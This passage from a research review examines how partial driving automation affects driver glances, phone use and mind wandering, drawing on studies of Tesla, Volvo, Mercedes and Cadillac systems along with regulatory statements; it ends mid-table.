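If drivers looked away because monitoring is tiring, the change should build up over minutes, as it did for Mackworth's radar operators. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, another MIT study, tested this with 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. The researchers coded where the owners looked and how they held the wheel around when they switched Autopilot on, during steady use, and around when they switched it off.

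As soon as drivers turned Autopilot on, the share of their glances going downward or to the centre stack rose above 18%, and hands-free driving increased by 32%. Both stayed at about the same level until shortly before the driver switched the system off.

Fatigue can't explain a change that happens straight away. Drivers seem to decide that once the car is steering, they can give that attention to other things. Some may even switch Autopilot on because they already want to do something else. For example, a driver who wants to enter an address might turn on Autopilot and then look at the screen for 3 seconds. Recordings can't show whether the automation made her safer, because that depends on what she would have done without it. It probably made a risky look safer if she would have entered the address while steering, but if she would have waited for a red light, it added a long look away from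 the road.

These findings don't rule out a slower change over weeks of use. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) found that drivers new to Autopilot spent more time looking off the road as their first month went on.

### Why averages mislead

Most off-road glances are short and a few are very long. Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019), in *A reference model for driver attention in automation*, found that the durations fit a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The researchers warn that a mean describes such lopsided data poorly.

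An invented example shows how much a mean glance duration can leave out. The first row below is a lognormal set of glances with a median of 0.8 seconds. In the second row, every glance is 25% longer. The third row is the first with one glance in 20, picked at random, changed to 4 seconds.

| Invented set of glances | Median | Mean | Longer than 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 0.80 s | 0.92 s | 4% |
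| Every glance 25% longer | 1.00 s | 1.14 s | 9% |
| One in 20 becomes a 4-second look | 0.83 s | 1.07 s | 9% |

In the second row, the mean rises by less than a quarter of a second, but the share of long glances more than doubles because every glance that used to last between 1.6 and 2 seconds now lasts more than 2 seconds. The third row has a smaller rise in the mean and almost no change in the median, but it is the most worrying of the three. More than half of its long glances last a full 4 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 410 feet. The share of glances over 2 seconds doesn't distinguish this row from the second, so it helps that Gaspar and Carney also looked at the worst clusters.

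Real data also show a larger change in long glances than in the mean. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the MIT disengagement data, the mean glance downward or to the centre stack was only 0.3 seconds longer with Autopilot on, while the proportion lasting over 2 seconds rose by 425%. The paper also notes that one of the Virginia studies found longer and more frequent glances away with automation, but no significant difference in the mean.

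Ebel and colleagues' study, the largest of its kind, used data from more than 100 cars in Mercedes-Benz's internal test fleet, recorded between October 2021 and January 2022. An eye-tracking camera behind the steering wheel logged looks at the touchscreen, and the car logged each touch. The researchers grouped touches into sequences, ending a sequence when the driver went more than 10 seconds without touching the screen. They dropped any sequence with a passenger aboard, because the passenger might have touched the screen. Of the 10,139 sequences left, 8,655 happened during manual driving, 770 with adaptive cruise control alone, and 714 with both adaptive cruise control and lane centring (Level 2).

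At Level 2, drivers' glances at the screen were 20% longer on average than in manual driving. The odds that a sequence contained at least one glance longer than 2 seconds were 3.6 times as high.

Odds overstate the change in probability when an event is common. The fitted model implies that on a typical trip about 28% of manual sequences contained a long glance, compared with about 59% at Level 2, so the probability roughly doubled. Ebel and colleagues report their 263% increase alongside MIT's 425%, but the two aren't directly comparable because theirs is a change in odds and MIT's is a change in a proportion. Part of the rise in long glances could also come from longer sequences, since a driver who looks at the screen more times has more chances to make a long glance.

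The researchers calculated the 20% figure on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the weight of very long glances. On that scale, a typical glance grows from about 1.25 to 1.5 seconds. They report a difference of 0.45 seconds between the ordinary means, which is probably larger because of a few very long glances.

This study also provides some of the better evidence that automation itself lengthens glances. Ebel and colleagues compared sequences at similar speeds and on similarly straight or curved roads, and glances were still longer with automation. On straight roads at 50 to 100 km/h, glances at Level 2 were 26% longer than in manual driving. Cruise control alone had nearly as much effect on straight roads as the full Level 2 system. In curves taken at over 100 km/h, though, glances were 47% longer at Level 2 than with cruise control alone. This fits the idea that drivers respond to what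 the system is doing, because cruise control leaves the steering to them. A tendency to use automation on easy roads would not obviously explain why the two systems differ mainly in curves.

This argument has limits. Only a small part of the 714 Level 2 sequences can have taken place in fast curves, and speed and curvature don't capture traffic or weather. The drivers were also using cars from a carmaker's test fleet, so they probably knew the systems better than most owners do. The study only covers people who were already using the touchscreen, so it measures how long they looked at the screen, not how much of the whole drive they spent looking away from the road.

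### Results that point the other way

Ford's study of Autopilot seems more reassuring. In *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018) recorded 16 daily Autopilot users in their own Teslas for three days. Their off-road glances were "somewhat similar" to those of people tuning a radio while driving manually, but much more variable.

Safety researchers have long used radio tuning as a benchmark for tolerable distraction, but it is still a distraction. The study did not find that Autopilot users look at the road as much as manual drivers with nothing else to do. Tuning a radio also takes a few seconds, whereas a driver may use Autopilot for most of a commute. A driver who keeps up that glance pattern for half an hour spends far more time looking away than one who changes the station once. The greater variability is also consistent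 with the long glances that other teams found.

Shutko and colleagues found that some owners mostly kept their hands on the wheel and others mostly didn't, but how much they looked at the road was unrelated to where their hands were. If this holds more widely, a steering-wheel sensor is a poor guide to whether a driver is watching the road.

The Volvo study behind the lognormal model more directly challenges the idea that drivers look away more when the automation is on. Morando and colleagues analysed about 163 hours of driving in Sweden in 2014 and 2015, on straight rural roads and highways at more than 60 km/h. An eye tracker recorded whether each glance fell inside an oval around the road ahead. About 4% of off-road glances lasted more than 2 seconds, with no statistically significant difference between assisted and manual driving.

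The study may have missed a difference because it had too few drivers. It had only 17, and just three contributed data to both conditions, so it mostly compared one group of people with another. If the people who used the assistance were naturally more careful, their caution could have hidden its effect. The number of glances can't be the problem, because the reported test statistics imply roughly 200,000 of them, enough to make even a tiny difference significant.

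The Volvos also did less of the driving than the Teslas. Volvo's lane keeping aid steered only when the car approached a lane marking, whereas Autopilot steers continuously. The Volvo drivers still had to steer, so they had more reason to watch the road. The Volvo results don't conflict much with the Tesla findings, and they fit the Mercedes pattern, in which drivers looked away for longer when the car did more of the driving.

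Even in the Volvo data, drivers spent a slightly smaller share of their time looking at the road with assistance on, even though their individual looks at the road were longer. The researchers explain that the share depends on how often drivers look as well as how long. This can't be the whole explanation, because looks at the road and away from it alternate. If the looks away didn't change, longer looks at the road should raise the share. The results probably conflict because one calculation weighted all drivers equally while the other compared stretches of road, which gives more weight to people who drove more. Both effects were small.

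The Volvo drivers also watched the road more when a car was close ahead, though the increase was smaller with assistance on. In earlier work with cruise control, the researchers had found that drivers looked back at the road when the system slowed for a braking car. They therefore distinguish between looking away from the path ahead and looking away from a threat. A 2-second look at the screen is less dangerous on an empty road than while closing on a queue, but both count equally as long glances. Adjusting to traffic is a partial defence at best, because some hazards give no warning. If the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle, for example, it won't slow down and prompt the driver to look up.

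Cooper and colleagues give a different reason for doubt. The extra time their Utah commuters spent on side tasks may have been due to when they chose to use the system. But the study mainly measured time spent on activities, so it would have missed a change if drivers tuned the radio for the same number of seconds but took longer looks at it, as the Mercedes drivers did with their screens.

### Looks away that serve driving

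Some glances that researchers count as off-road are part of supervising the automation. Drivers check the mirrors for traffic behind them before a lane change. Level 2 drivers also need the instrument panel to see their speed and whether the automation is still on, so the 13% of glance time that Gaspar and Carney's drivers spent on it isn't necessarily a lapse in attention.

Anderson and colleagues used two definitions of looking away from the road. The first counts any glance that isn't forward. The second excludes glances at the mirrors, side windows and instrument panel, but counts those at the centre stack, a phone, a passenger or an object in the car. They report that drivers looked away more with the automation on across their measures, so extra mirror checks are unlikely to explain the increase. The second definition still counts a look over the shoulder as looking away, although a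 careful driver makes one before changing lanes.

In the MIT disengagement data, automation changed where drivers looked as well as how long they looked. Driving-related glances away from the road were less frequent with Autopilot on than in manual driving, and glances downward or to the centre stack were the most common. Adding all off-road glances together therefore understates the change, because the drop in driving-related glances partly offsets the rise in other glances. Fewer mirror checks may be harmless if the driver isn't planning to change lanes, but they may also mean that she knows less about the surrounding traffic if she has to swerve.

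Drivers can have good reason to look away from the road when a system switches itself off. Fourteen people in the Boston area each drove a Cadillac CT6 for a month in 2018 or 2019. The car's Super Cruise system allows hands-free driving on mapped highways and uses a camera to monitor the driver. In the 10 seconds before Super Cruise disengaged on its own, about 80% of glances went to the road, 8% downward or to the centre stack, and 6% to the instrument panel. In the next 10 seconds, the share going to the road fell to 69% and the share going downward or to the centre stack fell to 3%, while the instrument panel's share rose to 24%, presumably because drivers wanted to know what had happened.

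After the automation handed back control, it took an average of 6.1 seconds before the drivers' glances began to return to the road, and they had not fully returned by the end of the 10 seconds. Their hands settled on the wheel much sooner, within about 1.5 seconds. The drivers had stopped looking at other things and were trying to work out what the car was doing, so counting only glances at the road would understate their attention. The delay is still a hazard, since a driver reading the instrument panel may miss the reason the system disengaged. The risk was usually modest because the car kept controlling its speed in 89% of the disengagements.

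Touchscreens make it harder to tell whether a glance away from the road is related to driving. Mueller and colleagues note that the 2020 Tesla Model 3 has no separate instrument panel. Its central touchscreen shows the car's speed and Autopilot's status along with maps, menus and entertainment. A camera can record that a driver looked at the screen, but usually not whether she was checking her speed or choosing a song.

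In the Mercedes logs of what drivers touched, the odds that a sequence included the map were 2.3 times as high at Level 2 as in manual driving, and the odds for lists, such as suggested destinations, were 1.6 times as high. The odds for ordinary buttons did not change. Ebel and colleagues suggest that drivers save visually complex tasks for when the automation is on. Looking at a map may help with the journey, but it does not help the driver notice a stopped car ahead. In other studies, many of the downward glances were probably at phones.

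### Newer software and hands-free systems

The best evidence on glances is old. The Mercedes recordings end in January 2022. *Finding windows of opportunity* appeared in a journal in May 2025, but the cars it studied ran Tesla software from 2021 and 2022, and their Autopilot monitored drivers only through the steering wheel. People still rely on this work when discussing newer systems. Wu (2026) reports in *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy referred to it at the board's 2026 meeting on the two BlueCruise crashes.

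Since then the systems have changed in ways that could make drivers look away either more or less. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes may discourage long looks away. The share of looks downward or to the centre stack was 8% in the Cadillacs, compared with more than 18% for Autopilot owners, which is consistent with this. But the Cadillac figure comes only from the moments before the system switched itself off, and the cars were on loan to people who may have been more cautious than owners. On the other hand, a car that handles more situations by itself gives the driver fewer reasons to look up.

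Tesla has published recent figures for FSD (Supervised), its Level 2 system for city streets and highways. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval, covers 513 million lane changes made with the system on in North America. In the 7 seconds before the lane change, the driver monitoring system had issued a warning in 2.5% of cases and a prompt to look at the road in 0.6%. Tesla takes this as evidence that drivers were highly attentive.

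A warning rate is a weak measure of where drivers look. It counts only the times they exceeded Tesla's limits, so a more lenient limit would produce fewer warnings from the same drivers. Ford's software missed the San Antonio driver's last looks away in the same way. Drivers also have a particular reason to look around in the seconds before a lane change. And there is no matching figure for manual driving, so the 2.5% can't show whether drivers looked away more or less than they would have without the system.

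Tesla also reports that more than 90% of its engineering drivers in Europe, whose job is to test the system, made at least one safety check before the car crossed the lane line. Tesla counted a look at the screen as a safety check, whereas the MIT team classed looks at the centre stack as unrelated to driving.

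## How often do drivers use a phone while the automation drives?

The most detailed count comes from 29 people who drove a Volvo with partial automation around Boston between 2016 and 2019. They typed on or otherwise manipulated a phone for about 0.9% of the time with the automation on and about 0.6% of the time when driving manually. They held a phone more often than they typed on one. Whether automation makes phone use more common is less certain than press reports suggest, partly because most studies count phones together with other distractions.

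### Owners and borrowers around Washington

In *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute analysed video of two groups of drivers in and around Washington, DC. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, sponsored the study. Thirty drivers used cars they already owned or leased, for about a year each. Another 120 each borrowed one of ten cars for four weeks. Most borrowers had little or no experience with driving automation, so the researchers gave them about an hour and a half of training.

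For the owners, the team drew 200 ten-second clips with both speed and steering assistance on. They paired each with a clip of the same driver at a similar speed and time of day, when the assistance was available but off. For the borrowers, they used unpaired 15-second clips from driving above 40 mph. Coders noted whether the driver did anything besides driving in each clip.

| | Owners | Borrowers |
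|---|---|---|
| Clips with automation on / off | 200 / 200 | 1,388 / 1,228 |
| Clips with a side task, automation on | 58% | 60% |
| Clips with a side task, automation off | 47% | 69% |
| Odds ratio, on relative to off (95% interval) | 1.54 (1.03 to 2.30) | 0.72 (0.61 to 0.86) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that side tasks were more common with the automation on. Owners did side tasks more often with it on, while borrowers did them less often.

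The borrowers' result is weaker evidence about phones than it looks, because most of the difference came from what the researchers call cognitive tasks, such as talking to a passenger or on a hands-free phone. For tasks that occupied the hands or eyes, borrowers showed no significant difference between Level 2 and manual driving. The researchers did not match the clips, so borrowers may simply have carried passengers more often on trips where they left the system off. An earlier analysis of the borrowers' recordings, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018), found distracting behaviour about equally common with and without the automation.

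Among the owners, the increase was in tasks that used the hands or eyes (odds ratio 1.81, 1.20 to 2.74). The matched clips make this the better comparison, but many of the owners' cars only nudged the driver back from a lane marking, which isn't true Level 2. The 12 Teslas were the cars known to steer continuously, and their drivers did side tasks about as often with the system on as off. With so few drivers, that lack of difference could easily be chance. The owners also chose when to switch the system on, as in most of the glance studies.

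Auto Dealer Today's *Driver Assistance Systems Cause Distracted Driving* (2019) made the owners' result sound larger than it was by reporting that experienced drivers were "nearly twice as likely" to drive distracted. That phrase is presumably based on the odds ratio of 1.81, which compares odds, not probabilities. If 30% of manual clips contained such a task (an assumed figure), an odds ratio of 1.81 would raise the share to 44%, which is about one and a half times as likely.

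None of this gives a rate of phone use, because Dunn and colleagues grouped texting with adjusting the heating, and holding a phone with smoking. They list phones separately only for crashes and near-crashes, where the numbers are small and hard to interpret. Borrowers had 24 such events with some form of automation on, 17 of which involved a side task. The coders logged 21 phone tasks in those events, so they must have counted some events more than once, for instance when a driver both held a phone and browsed on it.

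The percentages in the table are also shares of clips, not of time. A ten-second clip counts as having a side task even if the driver spends only two seconds changing the radio station. Longer clips are more likely to include such brief actions, so the borrowers' percentages are not directly comparable with the owners'.

### Pilot Assist drivers around Boston

In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues measured time instead and divided phone use into finer categories. The team came from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They lent people a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Analysts recorded the drivers' activities second by second and counted any that lasted at least half a second. They analyzed only driving above 25 mph on limited-access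 roads, about 139 hours in total.

The two studies separate different things in ordinary driving:

| Behaviour | Virginia study | Volvo study |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone | Combined with other manual tasks | Separate |
| Looking at a phone | No separate rate | No separate rate |
| Typing on a phone | Combined with other hand-and-eye tasks | Separate, as "manipulating" |
| Talking on a handheld phone | No separate rate | Separate |
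| Talking on a hands-free phone | Combined with talking to passengers | Separate |
| Using the car's own screen | Combined with other hand-and-eye tasks | Separate, as use of the centre stack |

Without a rate for looking at phones, the phone figures might miss drivers who look at one without touching it. Investigators think the driver in Tempe was watching a show this way. The Philadelphia BlueCruise driver, who may have been reading a phone held still against the wheel, would probably count as holding it.

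Volvo updated the cars' software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups: ten before the first update, ten between the two, and nine after the second. These are the shares of driving time for each group, with all modes of driving combined:

| Behaviour | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone | 1.9% | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| Talking on a handheld phone | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
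| Manipulating a phone | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Reaching for a phone | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Using the centre stack | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Using buttons on the steering wheel | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Eating or drinking | 4.7% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Grooming | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |

Every group spent more time eating and drinking than manipulating a phone. The nine people in Group C held a phone for an unusually high 9% of the time and spent 9.4% of their time in hands-free conversation. Someone may often have talked on speakerphone while holding the phone, but the study does not report how often people did both at once.

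Reagan and colleagues give separate results for Pilot Assist and manual driving only for some behaviours, and they split those results into the first and second halves of the month. Weighting each half by the hours driven gives a figure for the whole month. "Phone or car controls" covers the first six rows of the table above, and "all hand-and-eye tasks" adds activities such as eating and grooming.

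| | Hours with Pilot Assist | Manipulating a phone, on / off | Phone or car controls, on / off | All hand-and-eye tasks, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.6 | 3.2% / 0.9% | 6% / 5% | 11% / 14% |
| Group B | 3.0 | 0.5% / 0.4% | 6% / 5% | 11% / 12% |
| Group C | 25.9 | 0.7% / 0.6% | 25% / 8% | 32% / 17% |
| All drivers | 31.5 | 0.9% / 0.6% | 22% / 6% | 29% / 15% |

Only group A manipulated a phone much more with the automation on, and that result rests on very little driving. Judging by the average episode length, the group's 3.2% represents about nine episodes among ten people. These episodes were long, averaging 33 seconds, compared with 7 to 16 seconds in manual driving. At the study's average speed of 62 mph, a car travels more than half a mile in 33 seconds.

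Group C's drivers tripled their use of phones and car controls with Pilot Assist on, and they must have spent much of that time holding a phone. Even if they had done the other five behaviours only with Pilot Assist on, those would account for only about 4.2 of the 6.5 hours they spent using phones and car controls with it on. That leaves at least 2.4 hours of holding a phone, so they could have held one for anywhere from 9% to about 25% of their time with the system on.

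Holding a phone is a weaker sign of distraction than typing on one. The driver may be reading it, may be waiting for a reply, or may have forgotten about it. Holding the phone still leaves only one hand free for the wheel.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the percentages suggest. For phone and car controls combined, Reagan and colleagues found no significant difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving in any group in either half of the month. In the first half, group C's share was 24% with Pilot Assist and 8% without, but the odds ratio was 2.01 with an interval from 0.83 to 4.84. The interval is probably that wide because a few drivers account for much of the difference. Manipulating a phone, counted separately from car controls, was significantly more common with Pilot Assist for group A in the second half (odds ratio 3.35, interval 1.54 to 7.28) and for group C in the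 first (1.64, 1.08 to 2.49).

The clearest increases were in hand-and-eye tasks as a whole, and were significant for group B in the second half of the month and for group C in the first. Group B's increase came from eating, grooming and similar activities, which took up 24% of its Pilot Assist time in those two weeks. But the whole group used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in that period, so these activities took less than nine minutes in total.

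Group C dominates the overall figures because it did more than 80% of the driving with Pilot Assist. Unlike the others, its members had training that emphasised the system's benefits and drove with newer software. The researchers had also recruited them under different rules. In the IIHS press release *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan said the team couldn't be sure the software changes explained the differences.

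Heavy users like those in group C matter most for safety, since they do most of the driving with automation on. But it would be unwise to expect a quarter of all Level 2 driving to involve a phone or a button, because nine drivers are too few to represent millions of owners, and these nine were using a borrowed car. They also chose when to use Pilot Assist, which may explain some of the difference, as it may have for Cooper and colleagues' Utah commuters.

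### What owners say they do

Surveys suggest that a large minority of drivers are willing to do other things at the wheel. Dunn and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which about 30% of owners were comfortable with tasks unrelated to driving while adaptive cruise control was on. Ingrassia, in a presentation of AAA's research, puts the share at 25% among drivers who use forward-collision or lane-departure warnings, which do none of the driving.

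The surveys report the share of people who use a phone, while the video gives the share of time spent using one. The Volvo drivers manipulated a phone for less than 1% of the time, but this doesn't show that drivers exaggerate in surveys. If 30% of owners texted and each did so for 2% of their driving, cameras would record texting 0.6% of the time, and both the 30% and the 0.6% would be correct.

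Drivers may also feel comfortable with a task without doing it. "Other tasks" can mean texting to one respondent and drinking coffee to another. People may not admit to texting, because it is usually illegal, and they are likely to forget brief actions such as moving a phone from one hand to the other. Cameras don't rely on drivers' memory, but drivers who know researchers are filming them may leave the phone alone, at least for the first few days.

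Many surveys ask about intentions in imagined situations. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes an online survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. Some had cars whose systems stay on when the driver steers a little. These owners were 40% to 48% less likely than the others to say that they would stay hands-free in situations that most people would find unnerving. This is useful for comparing designs, but what people do when a lorry drifts toward them may differ from what they say they would do. The result also concerns hands-free driving and gives no estimate of phone use.

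Interviews can show how drivers decide when a distraction is acceptable, which video misses. Dunn and colleagues cite interviews from 2018 in which Tesla drivers all reported doing other things with the automation on. The drivers said that they had learned which situations were safe and that they left themselves a margin. Interviews can't show whether that margin was large enough.

### The NTSB chair's statement

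NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy discussed this evidence at the agency's March 2026 meeting on the two fatal BlueCruise crashes. An Associated Press report carried by the broadcaster WDBO paraphrased her as saying that drivers with automated systems on are "much more likely than other drivers" to focus on their phones or infotainment screens.

Homendy's prepared text, *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, is more cautious. It refers to "numerous studies" which found that drivers using partial automation are more likely to do things unrelated to driving. It does not mention phones or screens there, and it uses "more likely" rather than "much more likely". She may have added to the text when she spoke.

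She describes only one recent behavioural study there, a 2024 project by IIHS and MIT in which drivers learned to find "windows of opportunity" between alerts. This is the Tesla study by Mueller and colleagues, which IIHS announced together with the Volvo study in a press release that the Colorado Department of Transportation reposted. According to the release, drivers with Pilot Assist on were "much more likely to check their phones, eat a sandwich" or busy their hands and eyes in other ways. This is a plausible source for the wording in the news report, though nothing in her prepared text confirms it.

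The Volvo results support the press release only if its list is read as a whole. Drivers did more hand-and-eye tasks with Pilot Assist on, but only in some groups and some weeks. The study found no significant difference for phones and car controls combined, the measure closest to the press release's "cellphones or infotainment screens". Ebel and colleagues' Mercedes data can't show whether such use is more common with automation on, because they include only drivers who were already using the touchscreen.

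Homendy's prepared statement therefore fairly summarizes most of the research, although the Virginia borrowers are an exception. The stronger version about phones and screens may be true of current cars, but these studies do not establish it. The phrase "than other drivers" is misleading, because the researchers mostly compared the same people with the automation on and off. They did not show that people who buy these systems are more distractible than people who don't.

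### Texting under Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla has said that both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* quotes Tesla's statement that the systems "require active driver supervision and are not autonomous driving systems".

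In December 2025, a user on X asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, about texting with a new version of the software. Musk replied that it was allowed, depending on the surrounding traffic. This is hard to reconcile with a requirement to be fully attentive. The reply makes sense as a description of when the car will issue an alert, but owners could easily take it as permission.

Tesla can't give that permission, because state law governs phone use at the wheel. Nearly every US state bans texting while driving, and some go further. In Massachusetts, a ban on all handheld phone use took effect in 2020, after the Volvo study had ended. A person supervising a Level 2 system is still the driver, so these bans apply even if the car allows texting.

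The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, also treats Full Self-Driving as an assistance system whose driver must stay attentive and intervene when needed. It can press manufacturers to improve their safeguards. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to keep Autopilot users more attentive. NHTSA's two later investigations of Full Self-Driving deal mainly with the car's own behaviour. One, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations and crashes. The other, escalated in March 2026, concerns whether the system detects problems and warns drivers when visibility is poor.

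### Forty-three videos

In 2026 NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, cited the count in a letter to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy on 9 September. His press release, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026), called for immediate action against misuse of the systems. He asked Duffy to say by 30 September whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats.

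Other clips show owners who are awake but doing other things. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes one man playing a video game with a controller and boasting that he had beaten the eye-tracking camera. Another owner streams live television on the car's screen, and a third sits in a reclined seat typing on a laptop.

These videos are good evidence that such behaviour occurs and that the safeguards don't always prevent it, but they can't show how often. A sleeping driver is counted only if somebody notices, films the car and posts the video, and a journalist then finds it. The Star's *Sleeping at 104.6kph?* (2025) describes a woman who appeared to be dozing on a pillow in a Tesla in Oakland, California. A collision had slowed the traffic, and people in nearby cars took out their phones. Probably nobody would have recorded her on an empty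 highway at night.

Dividing 43 by the 3.2 million Teslas in NHTSA's visibility investigation would not show how often drivers fall asleep, because the count leaves out sleepers nobody filmed and might include people who were only pretending. It might also include drivers using a different system. Carscoops reports that it is unclear whether the car in one recent video was using Full Self-Driving or Autopilot.

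The count doesn't establish a trend either. Seventeen videos in part of 2026, compared with 26 from all earlier years, could mean that more drivers are falling asleep, or that more people are looking out for sleeping Tesla drivers now that the clips attract attention. Clips that owners make of themselves are even harder to interpret, because some of those drivers might have watched the road if they hadn't wanted something to post.

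## Does the mind wander more when the car is driving itself?

Studies on public roads have not shown that drivers' minds wander more when the car does part of the driving, but the evidence is thin. The best experiment tested adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver. Road studies of cars that also steer have mostly measured heart rate and brain waves, which can't show what a driver is thinking about. Drivers' minds also wander so often in manual driving that automation can't make them wander much more.

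### How often minds wander in manual driving

*Inside the commuting driver's wandering mind* (Burdett, Charlton and Starkey, 2018) provides the clearest baseline. It sampled the thoughts of 11 women in New Zealand as they drove between home and work. The researchers asked the drivers what they were thinking about roughly five times per drive, and collected 587 samples over 110 drives.

The drivers' minds were wandering in 63% of the samples. They were actively focused on driving in only 15% to 20% and thinking about nothing in particular in 18%. More than half of the wandering thoughts began with something the driver saw or heard. A driver who passes a bakery and starts planning a birthday party is no longer thinking about driving, but she is evidently still looking around.

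The rate in the commuting study is probably near the top of the range for manual driving. Before that study, 502 drivers reported in a questionnaire that their minds wandered most in their own cars on familiar roads (Burdett, 2018, *Mind Wandering During Everyday Driving*). The rate is still a relevant baseline because several of the studies of glances and phone use also followed commuters.

From a baseline of 63%, mind wandering could grow by a factor of 1.6 at most. Typing on a phone took up about 0.6% of the Boston Volvo drivers' manual driving, so it could grow a hundredfold. Even if automation strongly encouraged both, an experiment would find a smaller relative increase in mind wandering. But a modest rise could still matter. If mind wandering rose from 63% to 80% of samples, the share in which the driver's mind was not wandering would fall by nearly half, from 37% to 20%.

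Probes also can't show how long each episode lasts. A driver whose mind wanders for 6 seconds in every 10 and one whose mind wanders for 6 straight minutes in every 10 would both report it on about 60% of probes, but the second driver has much longer periods in which to miss something.

### The question changes the rate

Burdett's commuters described their thoughts, and the researchers sorted the answers afterwards. Other researchers ask drivers to choose between "driving" and "something else". The commuters had no particular thought in 18% of samples, and with only those two options they would have had to pick one. If they had always picked "something else", the mind-wandering rate would have been 81% instead of 63% for the same thoughts.

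Automation makes drivers' thoughts even harder to classify. A driver using it might wonder whether the car will brake for a lorry, which is a thought about driving that other drivers are unlikely to have. An unfamiliar system may therefore lower the measured rate of mind wandering just by giving drivers something new to think about.

Asking drivers after the trip tends to produce lower figures. In a French survey that Burdett cites, drivers estimated that their minds had wandered for 35% of their most recent drive. Some of the gap may arise because not all of these trips were commutes. But people also fail to notice when their minds wander. In laboratory studies, researchers have asked participants to press a button whenever they notice their minds wandering, and have also probed them. The probes routinely detect wandering that the participants had not reported.

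Probes can also prompt stray thoughts. Burdett points out that someone trying to stay on task may keep checking for stray thoughts, and that checking can bring them to mind. She notes that researchers usually use thought sampling to compare people rather than to establish an absolute rate.

Voinea, Gîrbacia and colleagues (2025), in *The Mind-Wandering Phenomenon While Driving*, reviewed 64 studies and put the rate of mind wandering at roughly 30% to 55% in surveys and on-road sampling, and at up to 65% in simulators. They attribute the higher simulator rates to monotony and the lack of danger. But Burdett's commuters came close to the simulator figure on real roads, so how familiar the route is and how researchers ask the question may matter as much. The review also needs to be used with care, because it repeats the French survey's results as those of Burdett's questionnaire.

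### An experiment with adaptive cruise control

Weaver, Roldan and colleagues (2022) report the most direct test on a public road in *The Effects of Vehicle Automation on Driver Engagement*. According to a 2021 summary published under the same title by the US Federal Highway Administration, 27 men and 21 women drove a 28.3-mile loop on a highway in Northern Virginia twice, once with adaptive cruise control and once without. The system held the speed the driver had chosen and kept a gap behind slower cars.

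Half the participants used the cruise control on their first drive and half on their second, so that practice on the route would not favour either condition. The team also varied how demanding the drive was by having half the participants follow a car that an experimenter drove at no more than 60 mph, which should make driving easier. The others took directions from an experimenter in the back seat.

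This design avoids the main weakness of most studies of glances and phone use, because the researchers decided when the automation was on and each driver drove the same road with and without it.

At random intervals of 90 to 150 seconds, a sound prompted the drivers to say whether they had just been thinking about driving or about something else. A drive at 60 mph would include about 14 of these prompts. The researchers also recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises briefly when a person sweats slightly in response to something.

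Women's minds wandered significantly less with the cruise control on than off, but men showed no significant difference. Skin conductance jumped more often with the cruise control on, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater alertness, while heart rate did not change. Drivers also steered more steadily with the cruise control on. Those following the experimenter's car left a longer gap, and those without a car to follow drove more slowly.

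The experiment would probably have detected a large increase in mind wandering, but it could have missed a small one. It tested 27 men, with 14 probes per drive. If their true rate of mind wandering was 63%, like that of Burdett's commuters, the difference between the two conditions would have a margin of error of at least 7 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a true rise of 5 points.

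The result for women is harder to interpret, because it is not obvious why cruise control would focus their thoughts but not men's. The difference appeared in only one part of a small sample, so it may be due to chance and needs replication.

A bigger limitation is that two-thirds of the participants were very unfamiliar with adaptive cruise control. They may have watched it closely because they didn't trust it, which would also explain the jumps in skin conductance. The researchers raise this possibility and warn that mind wandering may increase as drivers gain experience.

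The result also may not apply to cars that steer themselves. A driver using cruise control still has to keep the car in its lane, which may repeatedly bring her thoughts back to the road. In the Mercedes data, cruise control and Level 2 had similar effects on glances at the touchscreen on straight roads, but not in fast curves. If mind wandering follows the same pattern, the Virginia result may predict it fairly well for Level 2 on a straight highway but poorly on a winding road.

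### What heart rate and brain waves indicate

Road studies of Level 2 cars have relied mainly on physiological signals. Researchers record brain waves with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and report the strength, or "power", of the waves in each frequency band.

| Signal | What researchers usually take a rise to mean | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | More arousal or effort | Worrying about something other than driving |
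| Heart rate variability (variation in the time between beats) | Less arousal or effort | Time spent on a monotonous task |
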